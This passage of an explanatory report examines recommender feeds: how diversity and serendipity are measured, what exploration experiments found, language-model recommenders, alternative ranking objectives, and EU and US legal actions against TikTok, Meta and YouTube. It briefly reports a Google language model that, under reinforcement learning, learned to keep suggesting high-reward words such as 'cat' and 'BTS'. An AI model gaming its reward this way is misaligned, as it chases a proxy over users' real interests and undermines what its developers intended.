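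A feed also doesn't necessarily reduce someone to a single interest or identity. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) compare TikTok's algorithm to a crystal because it reflects self-concepts that have many sides and change over time. A person whose feed mixes ADHD, gardening and Korean cooking may feel that it describes them better than any single label.

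## Do these systems suppress serendipity?

A feed of videos about ADHD, gardening and Korean cooking is varied, but it may still leave out pottery videos the user would have loved. Researchers distinguish between diversity, novelty and serendipity. Diversity is how much the items in a feed differ from each other, and novelty is how much of the feed is new to the user. A recommendation is serendipitous if it is both unexpected and welcome.

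### Measuring variety and surprise

A simple measure of diversity is the chance that two posts drawn at random from a feed (with replacement, so the same post can come up twice) differ in topic:

diversity = 1 − Σₖ sₖ²

where sₖ is the share of the feed that is about topic *k*. If eight posts in ten are about football, one is about cooking and one is about travel, diversity is 1 − (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.34. If the split is four, three and three, it is 0.66.

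The formula treats all topics as equally far apart. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) point out that such measures can give two Beatles songs the same score as a funk song and a Gregorian chant. They gave each song an embedding, so that songs that often share a playlist lie close together. They then measured how tightly a person's songs cluster around the average of those songs' embeddings.

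Novelty depends on the user's history, so it can't be measured from the feed alone. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, measures it as the share of videos shown that come from topics the user has never interacted with.

Serendipity is harder to measure than either. A classic definition, quoted in *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025), requires the item to be surprisingly interesting and something the user might not have found otherwise. A platform's records don't show what someone expected or what they would have found alone. For *What Is Serendipity?* (2025), Binst, Michiels and Smets interviewed 17 people in Belgium about discoveries they had made through recommendations. One participant had heard so much about *Avatar* that a recommendation for it didn't surprise them, but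 they barely knew *One Piece* and were delighted by it. The platform's records could look the same for both.

Researchers have often measured unexpectedness as distance from a user's past behaviour, or as unpopularity. Either measure can miss real discoveries. Another participant liked a new wave song by a band from Belarus, found many similar bands through Spotify's song radio, and now goes to a festival in The Hague every year. The music was close to what the participant already liked, and much of its value came long after the first click. Binst and colleagues also cite work showing that the items that meet the usual technical definition differ considerably from those that users call serendipitous.

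### Why short-term systems explore too little

Exploration lowers engagement now but may raise it later. Suppose a user clicks on half of the football videos they see. There is a 10 per cent chance that they would love pottery and click on 80 per cent of pottery videos, and a 90 per cent chance that they would click on only 10 per cent. A first pottery video then has a 17 per cent chance of a click, compared with 50 per cent for another football video.

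If that one video revealed whether the user loves pottery, the system could gain 0.3 clicks on each later recommendation to users who do. Averaged over all users, the gain is 0.03 clicks per recommendation, so 11 more recommendations would make up for the clicks lost by showing the video. A system that counts only the next click would never show it. Real exploration loses more clicks than this, because one click or swipe reveals little about a person's tastes.

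Exploration can also benefit other users. Somebody has to be the first to see a new video, and if they like it, the system can recommend it to millions of others. An ordinary test of a new feed therefore makes exploration look worse than it is, because the users who get the new feed have to try the unknown videos, while the comparison group also gets the good ones they find.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this problem on a short-video platform with billions of users by dividing both the users and the videos, so that each group of users could see only its own share of the videos. In one group, the feed reserved some places for new and little-watched videos until each had received a set number of positive reactions. Over three months, about 50 per cent more videos in this group went on to reach 10,000 positive reactions without further help, and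 the increase was similar at 1 million and 10 million. The gap also widened in the short term because uploaders in this group produced more successful videos.

The researchers hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks to test whether a larger supply of successful videos benefits viewers. This reduced the number of satisfied daily users, with satisfaction estimated by a model based on surveys. The loss was larger when more videos were hidden, and it grew over time. This is only indirect evidence for exploration, because hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, which people may miss more than they would appreciate gaining the same number of new videos.

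In a third, more direct test, the system ranked each video by a score drawn at random from the plausible range for that user's response, rather than by its best estimate, so videos with uncertain scores sometimes came first. Over six weeks, the number of satisfied daily users rose and users reacted positively to 1.25 per cent more topics. Because this was an ordinary test with a shared catalogue, at least some of the benefit of exploration went to the users who were shown the uncertain videos.

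### Spotify in 2019

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment with 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks, the app showed everyone a row of ten podcasts to try. One group saw podcasts that a neural network had chosen largely based on their music listening. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

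Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9 per cent. Among people who played at least one podcast, each person's listening was 11.5 per cent less diverse, while diversity across listeners rose by 6 per cent. Listening was also slightly less diverse in parts of the app that the experiment had not changed, which suggests that the recommendations affected what people chose to look for on their own.

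The fall in individual diversity is less certain than the rise in streams because people played very few podcasts. The average user in the comparison group streamed 0.077 in two weeks, so many listeners probably played only one. For them, the measure reflects only how many category tags that podcast had, and Holtz and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the fall came from podcasts with fewer tags. Personalisation also attracted people who would otherwise have played nothing, so the two groups' listeners were different kinds of people. The researchers estimate that diversity also fell among those who would have listened either way, which largely resolves this second problem.

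Anderson and colleagues studied about 70 billion Spotify plays by more than 100 million subscribers in July 2019. The songs people chose themselves were almost always more diverse than those they heard through algorithmic playlists, radio and other programmed music. People whose listening became more diverse over a year had also shifted away from programmed music. At similar levels of activity, those with diverse tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify, and free users with diverse tastes were up to 35 points more likely to become subscribers.

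If diverse listening caused people to stay with a music service, a company that narrowed it to get more plays would lose money in the long run. Anderson and colleagues don't claim that diversity has this effect on staying, because people who love music may both listen widely and keep paying for it. People may also turn to recommendations when they want more of the same, in which case the algorithm isn't what makes their listening narrow.

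### How much TikTok explores

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, estimated how often TikTok relies on what it already knows about a user. They analysed 1,000 videos from each of 220 people who had donated their viewing histories. They counted a video as exploitation if it had a visible link to the person's earlier behaviour, such as a hashtag shared with a recent video the person had liked or watched to the end. Slightly over half of the videos qualified, but 20 per cent still did when the researchers shuffled videos between users. They therefore concluded that TikTok exploits known interests in 30 to 50 per cent of its recommendations.

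The true share could be higher, because TikTok can match a video to someone's tastes without any shared hashtag. The study also covers only the first thousand videos. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), which found that earlier audits reproduced poorly, used test accounts that liked or followed things. Their feeds shifted from exploration to strong exploitation after about 1,000 videos, where the earlier study's data end.

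Other tests also suggest that TikTok explores less once it has identified an interest. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), only about 10 to 20 per cent of videos fell outside the test accounts' interests, except during two phases of exploration. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, found that the more a feed amplified an account's interest, the fewer new hashtags it contained. But researchers usually give a test account only one or two interests, fewer than real people have.

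*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) examined the histories of 100 real users. Software sorted the videos into 100 groups by content, such as street interviews or make-up tutorials. On a typical day, people received videos from about 52 groups but spent half their viewing time on five of them. Over about six months, their top five groups took up only 22 per cent of their viewing time, because their favourites kept changing.

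TikTok therefore showed these people many more kinds of video in a day than they spent long watching. Their interests also seem less fixed than the idea of a filter bubble suggests. But some of the daily concentration and change may be chance, because the researchers picked the top five groups separately for each day. A group could enter the top five one day because of a few long videos and drop out the next.

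### Recommenders built from language models

An ordinary recommender learns from its own records which interests go together, so it has little basis for suggesting a combination that few users have tried. Engineers at Google and YouTube have used language models to get around this limitation, because the models have learned about the world from text outside the platform.

Wang, Liu and colleagues describe a language model that suggests new interests, and an ordinary recommender picks videos that match them. The engineers first trained the model on fewer than 8,000 examples of how users had moved between interests. Adding more examples from the logs did not make its suggestions more novel. The model also had a 40 per cent chance of repeating its training data, so more examples risked restoring the old feedback loop. The engineers then tried reinforcement learning based on users' reactions,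 but the model soon learned which words earned high rewards, such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys", and kept suggesting them.

That failure shows how easily rewarding popular responses can undo exploration, although it was partly technical because the model also lost the ability to answer in the required format. The engineers solved the problem by splitting the work between two models. One now makes five times as many suggestions as before, and the other, trained on users' reactions, picks the best ones. Users responded better to the videos, though the videos were slightly less novel.

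In *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM*, another Google team, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), trained a model to recommend serendipitous videos, using a definition that software can check. They counted a video as serendipitous if it shared a broad topic with the last one but not a narrow topic, as when a video about pastry follows one about sourdough. On the platform they studied, users were more satisfied with these videos than with ones on the same narrow topic. This is evidence that closer matches are not always better, but the definition doesn't require a video to be surprising, and a pastry video probably wouldn't surprise many bakers.

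*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how unfamiliar suggestions fared in a real feed. A language model summarised each user's interests in words and proposed related new ones, and the existing ranker then chose which of the resulting videos to show. The ranker showed videos from the new interests 41 per cent less often than videos from the familiar ones, but people were 13.6 per cent more likely to watch them when it did.

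The researchers infer that the ranker struggles to promote novel content. They may well be right, but the second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If the ranker applied a higher threshold to unfamiliar videos, the ones it showed would be unusually good, and the ones it rejected might have done badly if shown. Showing users a random sample of the rejected videos would settle this.

The way companies test recommenders can also discourage exploration. *NEXT* (2026) points out that tests on past data reward a model for predicting what users did under the old feed, and penalise it for sensible suggestions that the old feed never showed them. In a live test on a platform with about 100 million users, the paper's model increased the number of different videos people saw by 0.51 per cent and watch time by 0.53 per cent.

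These gains are small. For someone who watches for an hour a day, 0.53 per cent is 19 seconds, and the 0.04 per cent rise in watch time that Wang, Huang and colleagues report is under two seconds. But the gains show that some exploration is worthwhile even when a company judges it by engagement. A company that uses this test will still reject discoveries that make people put down their phones. Binst and colleagues interviewed someone who became a vegetarian after Netflix suggested a documentary about twins, and no measure of watch time would record that change as a success.

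Language models can also favour what is already popular. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models used without special training often do this less than traditional recommenders, but can amplify existing biases. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) found that the bias towards popular items persists.

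### Narrower than what?

Recommendations can offer less variety than an ideal feed but still more than a person would have found alone. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people listened to a wider range of music after they adopted Spotify. Once the researchers adjusted for that wider range, listeners' choices also became less alike. Spotify offers a huge catalogue as well as recommendations, so the study doesn't show that recommendations alone caused these changes. Few people ever had a perfectly varied alternative to streaming. *Follow the guides* (2021) compared streaming users' listening histories with French radio and found that radio was usually more repetitive, though it often played more songs by less popular artists.

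The variety each person consumes can also rise while everyone converges on the same items. Holtz and colleagues illustrate this with four users who each consume a different item, A, B, C or D. A recommender then leads all four to consume only A and B, so the makers of C and D lose their audience. By the formula above, each person's diversity rises from 0 to 0.5, while the group's falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

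Lee and Hosanagar's 2019 field experiment on sales found roughly this pattern, with individual diversity unchanged or higher and overall diversity lower. The podcast experiment found the opposite, partly because Spotify showed the same ten popular podcasts to everyone in the comparison group of the same age group, gender and country. Any personalised list would probably have made listeners differ more. Neither experiment shows what recommenders do in general. When one kind of diversity rises and the other falls, a platform can truthfully report an increase by measuring only the first.

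### Is more variety what users want?

Some users want more variety than they get. One participant in Binst and colleagues' study complained of feeling trapped when an app "hyperfixates" after a couple of likes, and another compared the experience to wearing blinkers. A third liked a few sad posts during a bad period and found Instagram's Explore page full of depressing ones within a day or two. That participant eventually left the platform.

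But participants welcomed unusual recommendations only if they were also intriguing, as *Squid Game* was for someone who normally watched quite different series. Adding four posts about golf and four about tax law to a football feed, for example, would greatly raise its diversity score but please very few football fans.

Masood and colleagues report that TikTok users like changes of topic, but that secretly removing a small share of the recommended videos at random made sessions worse. The order of a feed therefore seems to matter as well as its mix, and inserting random videos for variety might annoy people without helping them discover anything.

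The right amount of serendipity also differs between people. In an experiment on Spotify, Anderson and colleagues found that a close match to existing tastes mattered much more to listeners with narrow tastes than to those with broad ones. Someone who has happily played little but jazz for 30 years may not need more variety.

In a survey by Wang, Huang and colleagues, 71 per cent of users were strongly interested in more videos on a topic they already watched. That is good evidence against removing familiar topics, but surveys can't easily measure interests that people don't yet know they have. A platform could learn more by offering unfamiliar topics to a random group of users and asking them months later which ones they were glad to have found.

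## What happens when the objective is changed?

A company can keep a ranked feed and change what its ranking score rewards. There are four main ways to do this:

- It can count different signals, as YouTube did when it replaced clicks with watch time.
- It can keep the same signals and change their weights, as Facebook did with the angry face.
- It can add predictions of something other than engagement, such as a post's quality or a user's answer to a survey question.
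- It can let users control part of the ranking themselves.

But companies pursue objectives through more than the ranking score. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. They point out that companies also set goals for whole teams and use tests lasting a week or two to decide whether to launch new features. A company could therefore add survey predictions to its ranking score and then drop them because clicks fell during the test, in which case engagement would still be the real objective.

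### How a survey becomes a ranking signal

Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube asks what they thought of a video. Each user answers such questions about very few items, so the answers can't rank a feed directly. Instead, the companies ask about a random sample of posts and train a model to predict the answers from information they have about every post and user, such as the topic and the user's past engagement. The model can then estimate how any user would answer about any post. The companies add this estimate to the ranking score with its own weight, as they do with the predicted chance of a like.

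Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items. One reported that its predictions of people's answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained only 4 per cent of the variation. Even a correlation this weak can improve a feed, because the feed picks a few posts from a great many. If the scores follow a bell curve and the software picks the 17 posts with the highest predicted answers from 1,700 candidates, users would rate those posts, on average, about 0.53 standard deviations above the average candidate, which is higher than 70 per cent of candidates. The gain would be smaller for subjects that the model predicts badly, and several platforms found that the same model worked better on some kinds of content than on others.

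The wording of the question also matters. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Would this post make people angry?" Most posts are worth someone's time, so YouTube has offered a scale with one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding". The company also decides which stated preferences to ask about, so it can try out questions until it finds one that supports a change it already wants to make. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

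In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began ranking political posts partly by whether it predicted users would say they were "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. Facebook also trained a model on small signs of dislike, such as clicks on the "x" in the corner of a post. People use negative reactions only about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones, but ranking with this model cut what Facebook called viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent.

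Quality scores, unlike survey predictions, are the same for every viewer. A score might measure how likely a post is to be clickbait, or how toxic its language is. Another approach, bridging-based ranking, favours posts that get positive responses from people who usually disagree. X uses this idea to choose which Community Notes (user-written corrections) to show under a post. In 2020 Facebook found that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those popular with only one side.

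### What a two-week test can miss

Platforms often find that higher-quality content has lower predicted engagement, so raising quality usually reduces engagement at first, though the loss may be temporary. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-like, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

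Suppose a quality filter cuts each user's viewing by 0.5 per cent, but also lowers the share of users who leave each month from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent. Total viewing is lower at first, so a company that tested the filter for two weeks would reject it. But from the fifth month, viewing is higher than it would have been without the filter, and after two years it is 2 per cent higher.

Not every early loss turns into a gain, however. In one Facebook test of a mostly chronological feed, time on the site was down by 3 per cent after ten days and still falling. In the 2020 experiments with Meta, time fell by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed from 2016 saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day than others. A short test can therefore overstate how much engagement is lost by improving quality and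 understate how much is lost by giving up ranking.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that predicting engagement keeps users coming back, and that adding other signals can keep more of them. The evidence is better for quality scores than for surveys. Several platforms said privately that at least one of their survey models was linked to long-term retention, but the researchers knew of no clear public evidence of such a link.

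Facebook has also weakened the engagement weights. According to The Washington Post, when the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity didn't fall. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political and health content differently from the rest. A company doesn't need a single objective for the whole feed, because engagement can be a poor guide for ranking political posts but a reasonable one for recipes.

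These changes affect what people see much more than how they feel. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after its switch to "meaningful social interactions", it found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

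### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

Outside researchers have also built alternative feeds. Milli and colleagues' stated-preference feed and Brady and colleagues' redesigned Bluesky feed both contained less hostility than engagement-ranked feeds. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues tested whether such changes affect people's attitudes on large commercial platforms.

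The researchers chose three rankers through a competition and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied them to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American desktop users. Each of the 9,386 participants had the same ranker on all three platforms, except those in the control group, who kept their ordinary feeds.

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that software judged to show qualities such as curiosity, compassion, respect and reasoning.
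- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that contradict political expectations, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
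- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to the user's interests, up to 15 per cent of the feed.

The table shows the effects relative to the control group. The first two columns of results are in standard deviations and the rest are in minutes of desktop use a day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Ranker | Affective polarisation | Quality of experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
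|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| All five, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

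Affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on average. The measure combines how comfortable people would be having friends from each party with how warmly they feel towards each party's supporters, rated from 0 to 100 degrees. Participants rated their own side about 40 degrees warmer than the other, and the rankers narrowed this gap by 1.5 degrees, seemingly in part by making people cooler towards their own side.

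Well-being, empathy with the other side and support for political violence did not change significantly. Knowledge of the news did not either, even among people whose feeds included extra news.

The abstract reports an increase in negative experiences, but the index behind this result combines four questions. Two are about bad experiences, such as seeing content that was bad for the world, and two are about good ones, such as learning something useful. The fall in the index could therefore mean that people had fewer good experiences. Most of the fall came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which added posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had more attractive results, since it reduced polarisation without making the experience detectably worse, but the experiment was too small to establish that any one ranker was better than another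 at reducing polarisation.

The evidence for the fall in polarisation is only moderately strong. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, and if the rankers had no effect, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result among ten independent outcomes. All five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, which is reassuring, but less so than the same result from five separate experiments, because the rankers were all compared with the same control group. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the rankers started, the effect was about half as large and not significant.

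### Whether 1.5 degrees matters

The gap between Americans' feelings towards the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades. The rankers reversed about two and a half years of that growth, but this was less than 4 per cent of the whole gap.

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, gives three reasons to expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where most people use social media. People who become less hostile may share fewer hostile posts. And politicians and journalists might write differently if the ranking rewarded constructive posts. The first two reasons are plausible, but the third could work in either direction, since writers might learn to sound constructive without being so.

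Brief interventions, such as a conversation or a quiz, narrow the gap by an average of 5.4 degrees, but their effect wears off. The team contrasts this with the effect of a ranking change, which it calls permanent. The experiment lasted long enough for most of the novelty to fade, but the researchers did not survey people after removing the extension, so they can't tell whether the effect would last once the ranking change ended.

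The paper's title claims less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". This is roughly true of the three platforms combined, where use fell by 2 per cent (0.19 minutes a day from about 8.5), which was not significant at the 5 per cent level. It isn't true of every platform, because use fell by about 7 per cent on Facebook and 11 per cent on Reddit, and rose by about 11 per cent on X. Stafford makes the same objection in *Another algorithm is possible*. Facebook's owner, Meta, would gain nothing from the extra time people spent on X.

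The reported averages for time may also be wrong. They are almost identical to the figures in the paper's supplement for the two bridging rankers alone. A simple average of all five rankers is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. These changes are in the same direction as the reported ones, but the gain on X is less than half as large. The effect on X also depends on the ranker, since Diverse Approval cut time there by about 17 per cent.

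The researchers say they don't know why X differed. Stafford speculates that X's feed had become so infuriating that a calmer one made people stay longer. If so, X was missing an opportunity to improve both its feed and its business. Some people may also have moved between their computers and their phones, which the extension couldn't record.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

The Challenge changed feeds in many ways at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the position of one kind of post on X. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as support for political violence, hostility to the other party or opposition to working with it, and flagged posts with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

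In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans took part for ten days, with their feeds unchanged for the first three. For one group, the extension then pushed flagged posts so far down that people saw 91 per cent fewer of them than a control group did. These participants became 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party. In a parallel experiment, the extension moved flagged posts up, so participants saw about 11 more a day, and they became 2.5 degrees cooler. The true effects could be much smaller, since the margin of error for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

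Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees is the change in people's warmth towards the other party. The Challenge's 1.5, which Stray and colleagues call a similar result, is instead the change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. If about half of the Challenge's effect came from people cooling towards their own side, as its other results suggest, their feelings towards the other party improved by less than a degree.

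In short surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts reported feeling less angry and less sad while scrolling, by about 5 and 4 points out of 100. The difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) reports that the team is now looking into similar methods to improve mental health.

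The effect on the platform is less clear. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, the published version found that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, though they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. X might well reject the change if it judged by time spent, but a ten-day test can't show whether the change would make people more likely to stay on X in the long run.

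### Ranking by values and by accuracy

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks posts by values instead of engagement, using the same 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues used in their study of X. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, such as caring or achievement. Each user has a weight for each value, which can be negative, and the ranking score combines these weights with the model's ratings. The formula is much like X's, but uses values in place of predicted actions.

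In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, the researchers applied this to participants' own X feeds. One experiment took the weights from a questionnaire, and the other let people set them with controls and watch the feed change. Participants then saw the new and original feeds side by side, without labels, and tried to identify which was which. They could tell the feeds apart, but less well when they had combined several values.

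The two orders were almost unrelated. Their average rank correlation was 0.06, which means the two feeds put a given pair of posts in the same order only about 53 per cent of the time. This alone doesn't show that engagement ranking works against people's values, because an alphabetical order would probably correlate just as weakly. Recognising a feed also doesn't mean preferring it. Someone who values caring may not want to read many posts about it, and may care more about whether a feed leaves time to visit a sick friend.

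A feed can also be optimised to make people better informed. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an experiment that Jason Burton and colleagues published in 2026. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs about the topics before and after reading three posts on a feed. The researchers compared five ways of choosing the posts: at random, by total engagement, by approval from the reader's own political side, by approval from both sides, and by how much a post was likely to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs.

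Choosing posts that the reader's own side approved of produced more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other method did. Choosing posts that both sides approved of increased agreement in some cases, and choosing them for accuracy made factual judgements more accurate than random or engagement-based selection did. However, the feed had only three posts, and the researchers measured beliefs right after people had read them. Real platforms also don't choose posts purely by which party likes them.

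However, readers rated the posts their own side approved of as more insightful, even though these posts misled them the most. Surveys can correct for things people regret but not for mistakes they don't notice, so a platform that replaced likes with the survey question "Was this insightful?" might have chosen the same posts.

### Whether people use the controls

If users could decide what their feeds optimise for, companies would not have to choose one objective for everyone. In 2025, TikTok added sliders that let people ask for more or less of a topic, and in December Instagram added a page where users can see and edit the interests it has inferred. Bluesky lets people subscribe to feeds built by other users, and some members of the Challenge team are developing GreenEarth, open-source software that would offer prosocial rankings there.

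Few people have used such controls. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few per cent of users used any control other than following accounts. Between 1 and 10 per cent of Twitter users had opted out of the ranked feed, though the share was higher among Gauthier and colleagues' volunteers.

Low use of controls doesn't show that people are happy with what they get. When Instagram let people hide the number of likes on posts, only 0.72 per cent did so. When it hid the numbers by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. Many users evidently didn't care enough either way to change a setting, or didn't know that they could. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold. Platforms have tried prompting people during a session and putting the control on every post, among other methods.

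A language model could make controls easier to use by letting people describe the feed they want in their own words. Participants at the workshop liked the idea but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write sentences.

Even rarely used controls can improve the feeds of people who never use them. When someone hides or downvotes a post, the platform can treat that as evidence that the post is low quality and show it to fewer people. Groups can exploit this by reporting posts they want to suppress, so some platforms limit how much these signals count, or give less weight to users who have misused them.

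## What have courts and regulators required?

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on large online platforms. The Commission objects to the feed's "rabbit hole effect" with videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. Most legal action against social media companies has concerned children's access to the apps or features such as autoplay, but this finding also concerns the signals the feed uses to rank videos.

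### TikTok and the Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including whether and how their recommender systems contribute to those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The European Commission therefore has to show that TikTok assessed a risk poorly or did too little about it, not that its feed made anyone ill. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did both.

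According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok used the term "Concentrated Content" in its 2025 risk report and accepted that repeated viewing can harm people even when every video follows the rules. TikTok rated the risk medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. But this rating covers a group of risks, including dangerous challenges, and TikTok supported it partly with figures on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed.

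Those figures can't show whether the main safeguard works. The safeguard is software meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes, and it applies to videos that TikTok permits. Someone could still receive five sad videos in a row, however many other videos TikTok had deleted. Isola adds that the report doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates. A more useful figure would be the share of users for whom, for example, more than a fifth of a week's videos are about one distressing subject, with and without the safeguard.

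According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission considers TikTok's safeguards ineffective for two reasons. TikTok's attempts to vary the feed don't sufficiently reduce how often people see similar videos. Pressing "not interested" may also have little effect, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly.

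TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it already gives users direct control over what they see, according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

Dropping viewing time as a signal would remove the mechanism that sent so many mental health videos to the test accounts described earlier. However, skipping a video also affects viewing time, so without that signal people would have to press a button to see less of something. Few people press such buttons, so the change would help most if TikTok also got users to state their preferences more often. It would do little for people who like the videos that upset them.

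The November finding followed one in February 2026 on addictive design. IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) reports that the Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also thought users could dismiss the app's time limits too easily. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and "adapting" the recommender, but the November finding is more specific about how to adapt it.

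Neither finding is final. TikTok can inspect the Commission's files and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The investigation, which began in February 2024, is slow compared with the weeks or months in which a company can rewrite its feed.

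Meta faces similar proceedings. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the Commission issued preliminary findings in April 2026 on Meta's failure to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook, and in July on addictive design features, including infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In the United States, people who say the apps harmed them have taken the companies to court. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to Kaley G.M., a 20-year-old who had used YouTube and Instagram since primary school. She said the apps had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. The jury decided that the companies had designed and run their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the risks, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube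 found liable on all charges*. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70 per cent. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled with her before the trial.

Her lawyers attacked the design of the apps because Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law, generally shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing a large group of similar cases, had ruled that neither Section 230 nor the right to free speech blocked all such claims. According to Cybernews' *Meta, Alphabet, ByteDance must face social media addiction lawsuits*, she gave the example of failing to check users' ages, which can cause harm distinct from that of seeing particular posts. She dismissed some other claims about defective design.

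The legal distinction between design and content is easier to draw for a missing age check or autoplay than for a ranking algorithm. Ranking affects people mainly through the posts it selects, so a claim against it can look like a claim about content.

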